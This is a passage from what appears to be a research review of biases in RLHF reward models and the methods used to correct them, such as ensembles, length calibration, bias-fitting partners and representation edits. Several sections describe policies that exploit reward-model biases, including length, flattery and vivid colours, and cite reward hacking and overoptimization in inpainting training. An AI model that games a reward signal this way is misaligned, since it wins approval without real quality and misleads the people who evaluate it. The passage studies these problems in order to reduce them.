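Training against the ensemble came within 1.4 points of training on true answers. Removing the ensemble lowered accuracy markedly, but removing the adjustable reward or the selection of attempts also lowered it, so pooling was not the only cause of the result. Every method without labels, including this one, reduced the share of problems solved at least once (last column), while training on true answers raised it slightly.

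Mistakes that both policies make are a likely cause. When the pooled majority answer was wrong, the rewards were off by 50.5 on average, on a scale where 100 means every reward was the opposite of what it should have been. Training on all the attempts equally would have given an average error of 65.5, so the method reduces the damage from a false consensus, although it can't detect one.

Tan and colleagues also found evidence for a premise of the conservative rules, that overrating does more harm than underrating. They trained a small model on arithmetic with artificial errors in the reward, keeping the total amount of error constant. The model ended up less accurate when the errors mostly overrated wrong answers than when they mostly underrated right ones.

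Two policies may have succeeded where four evaluators had failed partly because the two ensembles formed their judgments differently. The evaluators read the solution, so a policy could raise its reward with confident wording. The pooled vote rewards an attempt only for reaching the answer that other attempts reached, so wording doesn't affect the reward. Wrong answers in mathematics also tend to differ from one another, which makes agreement more informative than it would be for essays. The advantage may not carry over to tasks where responses have no short final answer to compare.

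### Balanced pictures

Among these experiments, image inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture, comes closest to combining reward models with opposite biases. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with nine published reward models. For each picture they generated 16 candidates, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training, and applied direct preference optimization. Their ensemble chose each pair by the candidates' average rank across the nine reward models, which avoids the mismatch between their scoring scales.

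Two members had contrasting tastes. Training with HPSv2 led to bright pictures with complex compositions and vivid colours, and training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. The researchers describe the ensemble's pictures as balanced. GPT-4 rated the results out of 100 on two test sets:

| Inpainting model and test set | Before training | HPSv2 | PickScore | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
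| BrushNet, BrushBench | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| BrushNet, EditBench | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | 67.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |

In every row, one of the two members narrowly beats the ensemble, and the ensemble beats the other. PickScore does best with BrushNet, whose pictures are already vivid, and HPSv2 does best with FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plain. The useful correction was between the reward model's bias and the inpainting model's, since favouring muted colours helps when the starting pictures are too colourful. The ensemble is a good choice for a developer who doesn't know which member suits which model.

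The follow-up paper, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4 to score the pictures for brightness, composition and colour. The ensemble's scores fell between PickScore's and HPSv2's on all three features for both inpainting models. For BrushNet, the colour scores were 70.6 with PickScore, 78.5 with the ensemble and 81.3 with HPSv2. Across the three features, the ensemble's scores were 74% to 82% of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's with BrushNet, and 53% to 58% of the way with FLUX.1 Fill.

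This looks like a compromise. If the biases had cancelled, the ensemble should have moved towards whatever was best for each inpainting model. For BrushNet, GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the PickScore pictures, yet the ensemble's pictures looked more like HPSv2's. The votes of the other seven reward models may have pulled the ensemble in that direction.

The two tastes may not lie on opposite sides of what people want. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data. In HPSv2's data, the preferred pictures scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. PickScore's raters were therefore close to neutral on these features, while HPSv2's raters liked vivid pictures. Averaging the two reward models keeps half of HPSv2's bias if the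 neutral raters are typical of the public, but weakens a correct preference if HPSv2's raters are typical.

GPT-4's ratings can't settle the matter. On 500 pairs of pictures, GPT-4 picked the one that volunteers preferred 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. It was a somewhat better judge than the members, but the ensemble trailed the better member by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and Yuan and colleagues give margins of 0.4 to 1.2 points for GPT-4's ratings of the two inpainting models before training. The ratings also combine visual appeal with structure and faithfulness to the prompt, so they don't show how bright a picture should be. Volunteers compared finished pictures from the ensemble's models with those from other inpainting systems, but not with those from models trained on a single reward model.

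The ensemble had a clearer advantage when training used more data and more candidates per picture. When training used HPSv2 alone, the other reward models' scores kept improving but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell, which the researchers attribute to biases that several reward models share. The ensemble gave the best results in these runs, so it seems to have delayed overoptimization as well as moderated the pictures' appearance. But the follow-up reports that the original ensemble still suffers from reward hacking, and proposes a version that calibrates the members' scores against each other.

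### What members share before they diverge

These results fit the rule of thumb that an ensemble reduces errors that arise after its members' histories diverge, but passes on errors that were there before or that come from a source all the members depend on.

| Ensemble | Where the members differ | Errors reduced | Errors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues, fine-tune | seed in fine-tuning | accidents of fine-tuning | overrating that comes from the shared pretrained model |
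| Eisenstein and colleagues, pretrain | seed in pretraining | accidents of pretraining as well | lists, long and copied summaries, missing numbers |
| Rentschler and Roberts | developer | fluctuations in the reward | approval of confident but empty reasoning |
| WARM, tested by Hahm and colleagues | fine-tuning settings | random error in the scores | the keyword bias in the preference data |
| Tan and colleagues | questions used in training | one policy's confident mistakes | mistakes that both policies make |
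| Shen and colleagues | developer and preference data | the more extreme tastes of single members | biases common to several members |

The four evaluators do not fit the rule well, because their developers trained them separately from the start. Their common weakness may come from training on similar web text, or from something about small language models in general. Having different developers is a poor guide to whether two members' histories differ, as Kohli's correlations between judges also suggest.

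For a bias that comes from preference data, the rule implies using members trained on different people's choices. The inpainting ensemble is the only one in the table with such members, and the only one whose members have clearly contrasting preferences. But disagreement among such members may reflect differences in what people like as well as the reward models' mistakes, and averaging treats both the same way.

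## Testing whether the bias has gone, and removing it directly

Afrin and Shihab proved that an ensemble's own scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. A better average rating can come from either a compromise or a cancellation, so a developer has to test the trained policy to find out which occurred.

### A test in five steps

1. Train one policy against the ensemble and one against each member, and compare them at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The ensemble has added nothing if the best single member does as well at that distance.
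2. Plot the suspect feature, such as average length, throughout training. It is a bad sign if the feature keeps changing after outside ratings have stopped improving.
3. Divide the prompts by whether the right answer needs more or less of the feature than the trained policy provides. In a compromise, the policy gives too much on some prompts and too little on others.
4. Change the members' weights, or drop a member, and train again. In a compromise, the feature follows the weights, and one group of prompts improves while the other gets worse.
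5. Judge the answers with evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or exact checks of facts and calculations. The ensemble has failed if its score rises and this evidence doesn't.

Comparing policies at the end of training can make an ensemble look better than it is. Suppose a developer averages the reward model r = q + f with another that gives every response nearly the same score. The average halves every difference in score, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier model with normally distributed features, the policy trained on r alone at β = 1 gains one unit of quality and drifts one unit in length, at a KL divergence of 1 nat. The policy trained on the average gains half a unit and drifts half a unit, at 0.25 nats. The ensemble seems to have halved the length drift, but training on r alone with β = 2 gives the same policy.

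Plotting the biased feature during training can reveal a bias that the reward curves don't show. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tracked output length while training one policy on an ordinary reward model and another on a model with less length bias. Both rewards rose steadily, but length kept growing under the ordinary model and levelled off after a slight rise under the other. Levelling off doesn't prove that the bias has gone, because a KL penalty or an opposing ensemble member can also stop the growth.

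To divide the prompts, a developer needs evidence of what people want, such as answers people wrote or comparisons they made. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided a test set into pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model could be right more than half the time by looking only at length.

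Reweighting also moves the feature if two biases cancel exactly at equal weights, because any other weights bring some bias back. In that case, the answers were right before the change, so they get worse on both groups of prompts. If the feature doesn't move at all, the members may share the bias, as with the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. This step takes less compute with best-of-n, since a developer can score a set of samples once and then see which ones win under different weights.

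Human ratings matter because automatic judges may share the ensemble members' biases. Shen and colleagues compared their policy's answers with answers from the starting policy and an ordinary RLHF policy, and with the preferred answers in the dataset. People favoured the new policy in all three comparisons, but GPT-4 and AlpacaFarm, an automatic evaluation system, gave it win rates 2 to 8 percentage points higher than people did. Against the ordinary RLHF policy, the win rate was 57.5% with people, 59.6% with GPT-4 and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm. The human evaluation used a limited number of samples, so these gaps are rough estimates.

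### The test on an invented set of results

In this example, reward models A and B again have targets of 400 and 100 words, and each prefers a length halfway between its target and the length the prompt needs. Half of the prompts need 50 words and half need 450, so the right average length is 250 words. All the trained policies below have the same KL divergence, and the last three columns give the share of answers that people rated as good.

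| Policy | Words, short prompts | Words, long prompts | Words, all | Good, short prompts | Good, long prompts | Good, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 110 | 260 | 185 | 76% | 44% | 60% |
| A alone | 225 | 425 | 325 | 49% | 79% | 64% |
| B alone | 75 | 275 | 175 | 79% | 49% | 64% |
| Equal weights | 150 | 350 | 250 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% A, 30% B | 180 | 380 | 280 | 63% | 75% | 69% |

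Overall, the ensemble with equal weights beats both members at the same KL divergence. The average response grows from 185 words to exactly the 250 that readers want, then stops growing. A plot for all prompts together would therefore suggest that the biases have cancelled.

The split shows that the biases haven't cancelled. Answers are 100 words too long on the short prompts and 100 words too short on the long ones. On the short prompts, training raised the length from 110 words to 150, further from what readers want, and the share of good answers fell from 76% to 70%.

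Giving A more weight adds 30 words to both kinds of answer. Scores rise by five points on the long prompts and fall by seven on the short ones, so the equal-weight policy was a compromise. If the biases had cancelled, scores would have fallen on both.

In the ratings, B reaches 79% on short prompts and A reaches 79% on long ones, so a developer who could tell the prompts apart would gain nine points by using the better model for each. Fixed weights can't do this. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, ALBM, that adjusts the reward to the prompt for a similar reason.

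### Estimating a bias and subtracting it

A developer who knows which feature causes the bias can estimate the bias and remove it from a single reward model, instead of looking for an ensemble member with the opposite bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this after the model has scored a set of responses, with no new labels or training.

Their method compares each response with others of similar length. Suppose a 120-word answer scores 2.1 and a 380-word answer to the same prompt scores 2.9, so the longer one wins by 0.8. The calculation then has three steps:

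- Collect the scores of responses near each length, whatever their prompts. Near 120 words the scores are 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1, with a mean of 1.4. Near 380 words they are 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9, with a mean of 2.6.
- Subtract each mean from the corresponding score. The short answer gets 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7 and the long one gets 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3.
- Compare the results. The short answer now wins by 0.4, because it is further above the usual score for its length.

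Three neighbours are enough for an illustration, but Huang and colleagues leave a pair unchanged if it has fewer than ten. Their preferred version replaces the local mean with a locally weighted regression, which fits a short line through the nearby points and gives closer points more weight. It then reduces the influence of outliers and fits the line again. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

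The correction relies on three assumptions. There must be enough responses at every length, the bias must change gradually with length, and true quality must be unrelated to length across the dataset. The last one matters most. The mean score at length ℓ estimates

b(ℓ) + (average true quality of responses of length ℓ)

and the method subtracts both terms. If longer answers really are better in the dataset, calibration removes that difference along with the bias.

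Across 33 reward models, regression improved the score on the original RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points, and applying a fixed length penalty before the regression raised the gain to 3.11. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty alone did nearly as well, with a gain of 2.75, after Huang and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale and tuned the penalty's strength.

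They also used calibrated scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and statistically adjusts for length. Llama-3-8B won 41.8% of comparisons after training with one reward model's original scores and 51.4% after training with the calibrated scores. Its answers averaged 2,404 characters with the original scores and 1,867 with the calibrated ones, compared with 1,967 before training.

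### When the correction goes too far

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the same calibration on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. A reward model with no preference for style should do about equally well on both.

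| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, calibrated for length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM, original | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, calibrated for length | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers, although the model's overall accuracy suggests it had no effect. The original model did 39 points better when the correct answer was the elaborate one, and the calibrated version does 20 points worse. The same method reduced GRM's gap from 41 points to less than three. To learn whether calibration had reduced the bias or reversed it, a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for pairs where the correct answer is the elaborate one and pairs where it isn't.

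The outcome also depends on the data. On RewardBench, calibrating FsfairX lowered its score by only 1.7 points on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and raised it by 8 points on the rest.

Huang and colleagues make the strength of the correction adjustable, because the feature it removes is sometimes wanted. They multiply the estimated bias by a constant γ before subtracting it, so γ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged and γ = 1 applies the full correction. If every prompt in a dataset asked for concise answers, for instance, true quality would depend on length and the full correction would be wrong. On RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, the best γ was 1.4.

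The same value of γ or the same estimated curve still applies to every prompt. A model that overrates length on short questions and underrates it on long ones would keep both errors, because calibration removes only the average error at each length. The compromise in the invented results would remain for the same reason.

### A deliberately biased partner

In 2023, Shen and colleagues tried to keep length bias out of the reward model during training. They used a product of experts, which combines models by multiplying their outputs or, equivalently, adding the logarithms. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a partner with 560 million. The partner had a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. Random noise in its input obscured the meaning of the text, so length was one of the few features it could use.

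The two models learn from the same human comparisons, and the training loss depends on the sum of their scores. Suppose the partner already gives the longer answer a one-point lead and the main model gives both answers the same score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the strength of the push on the main model is 1 minus the probability that the pair of models gives to the human choice:

- If people preferred the longer answer, that probability is already 73%, so the push is 0.27.
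- If people preferred the shorter answer, the probability is only 27%, so the push is 0.73.

Without the partner, both pushes would be 0.5. The main model therefore learns most from the comparisons that length gets wrong. If the preferences reflect q + k·f and the partner learns k·f, the main model only has to learn

(q + k·f) − k·f = q

The term −k·f acts as an opposing bias, and it has the right size because training fitted it to the same preferences. In an ordinary ensemble, the second member's bias would have the right size only by luck. Shen and colleagues discard the partner model before reinforcement learning and use only the main model's score.

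The partner has to be weak. A partner with 560 million parameters predicted 56% of human choices, close to what always picking the longer answer achieves on Zhao and colleagues' related test set. One with 7.1 billion predicted 67%, so a larger partner evidently learns some real quality too, which the main model then gets less training signal to learn.

The method reduced the length bias but did not remove it. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA. In one experiment, reinforcement learning made answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the new one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some length bias may remain.

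### Fitting the shape of length bias

A fixed length penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra token. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward models' bias was steep for answers below about 100 tokens, then nearly flat, and sometimes slightly negative for long answers. Suppose the bias adds one point per 100 tokens up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of half a point per 100 tokens would remove only half of the bias among short answers and create a new bias against long ones. A 300-token answer would lose a full point relative to a 100-token one.

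The method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve instead. It starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict the model's scores from length alone. The reward model then continues training on human comparisons, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the bias changes.

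| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

As with FsfairX, overall accuracy hardly moves, but the split improves. The two groups end up much closer together, and neither model overshoots. Choosing the best of eight answers with the new Qwen reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. Zhao and colleagues question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

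### Removing several biases at once

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIR, a method that can handle more than one bias. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and captures curved relationships as well as straight ones. While the reward model learns from comparisons, a small classifier uses the reward model's internal representation to predict which of two answers is longer. Training penalizes the reward model for making this prediction easy. A second classifier can do the same for sycophancy.

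When tested on length alone, DIR reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, so most of the correlation remained. To test both biases together, Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to answers in 40% or 80% of the training data, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then added the sentence to the rejected answers in a clean test set and measured how often the reward model still chose correctly.

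| Biases targeted | Correct despite flattery, 40% altered | Correct despite flattery, 80% altered | Length correlation, 40% altered | Length correlation, 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 79.7% | 0.481 | 0.467 |
| Sycophancy | 88.6% | 86.2% | – | – |
| Length | – | – | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| Both | 84.4% | 85.1% | 0.445 | 0.424 |

DIR reduced both biases when it targeted them together, but each by less than when it targeted that bias alone. With 40% of the data altered, the gain against flattery shrank from 6 points to less than 2. DIR doesn't seem to have overcorrected. With 80% of the data altered, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 37.6% to 45.2%, while accuracy on the easy pairs stayed within 0.3 points.

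Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining the reward model by editing only its last layer, a list of weights w that turns the internal representation into a score. For each of seven named features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, they find the direction C in which the representation changes with the feature. They then remove part of w along that direction:

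w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Suppose w and C each have one entry for correctness and one for length. If w = (1, 1) and C = (0, 1), the edit at λ = 1 changes w to (1, 0), which removes the length bias. If longer answers also tend to be more correct, C might be (0.2, 1), and the same edit gives about (0.77, −0.15). The model then gives correctness less weight and penalizes length. To limit such damage, BiasReducer chooses the edit that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two points.

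For each new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly they affect the scores, without using preference labels. One version applies the top edit, and another combines up to four edits. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models.

| Method | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training on augmented data | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
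| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The single edit gains 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, and the combined edits gain 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9. The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret because that test contains only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The hard pairs of RM-Bench are one-sided in a similar way, so neither test can reveal overcorrection.

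Policy training provides better evidence. When trained with an edited reward model, Qwen3-4B wrote answers averaging 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers also became shorter and less sycophantic, with almost no change in quality.

Shinoda and colleagues intervene deeper in the network, on neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity, so that the feature can no longer affect the score through them. The neurons they change make up less than 2% of the total and are mostly in the early layers.

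This method changes the reward models only slightly, perhaps too little. It changed only 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, compared with 21,500 in GRM. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6%, and FsfairX slipped from 49.8% to 49.0%. Llama-3-8B still benefited from training on the edited scores. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX.

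### When to use an ensemble instead

All these methods need someone to name the bias. BiasReducer works from a list of seven features and the neuron method from a list of five, so a bias outside the list stays in the score. Training may shift the policy towards that bias, as happened with the length penalty Lamparth and colleagues tested. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected GRM for length and trained Gemma-2-9b on its preferences, the policy used more exclamation marks, 0.62 per answer instead of 0.50.

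An ensemble is the better choice when most of the error has no name. Suppose each of J members has a known bias with variance s, which they all share, and other errors with variance u, which are independent. Removing the known bias from one member leaves an error variance of u. Averaging the uncorrected members leaves s + u/J. Averaging is therefore better when

u · (1 − 1/J) > s

With four members, the unnamed errors must have at least a third more variance than the known bias. Random noise and the chance effects of a single training run are part of u, and no list of features will remove them.

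A developer can also correct the members and then average them. If s = 1 and u = 1, correcting one member leaves an error variance of 1, averaging four uncorrected members leaves 1.25, and averaging four corrected members leaves 0.25. This assumes that the correction removes only bias. If the developer calibrates every member for length on the same dataset, and longer answers really are better there, the calibration removes credit for the same real quality from every member's score. This gives the members a new shared error, which averaging doesn't remove.
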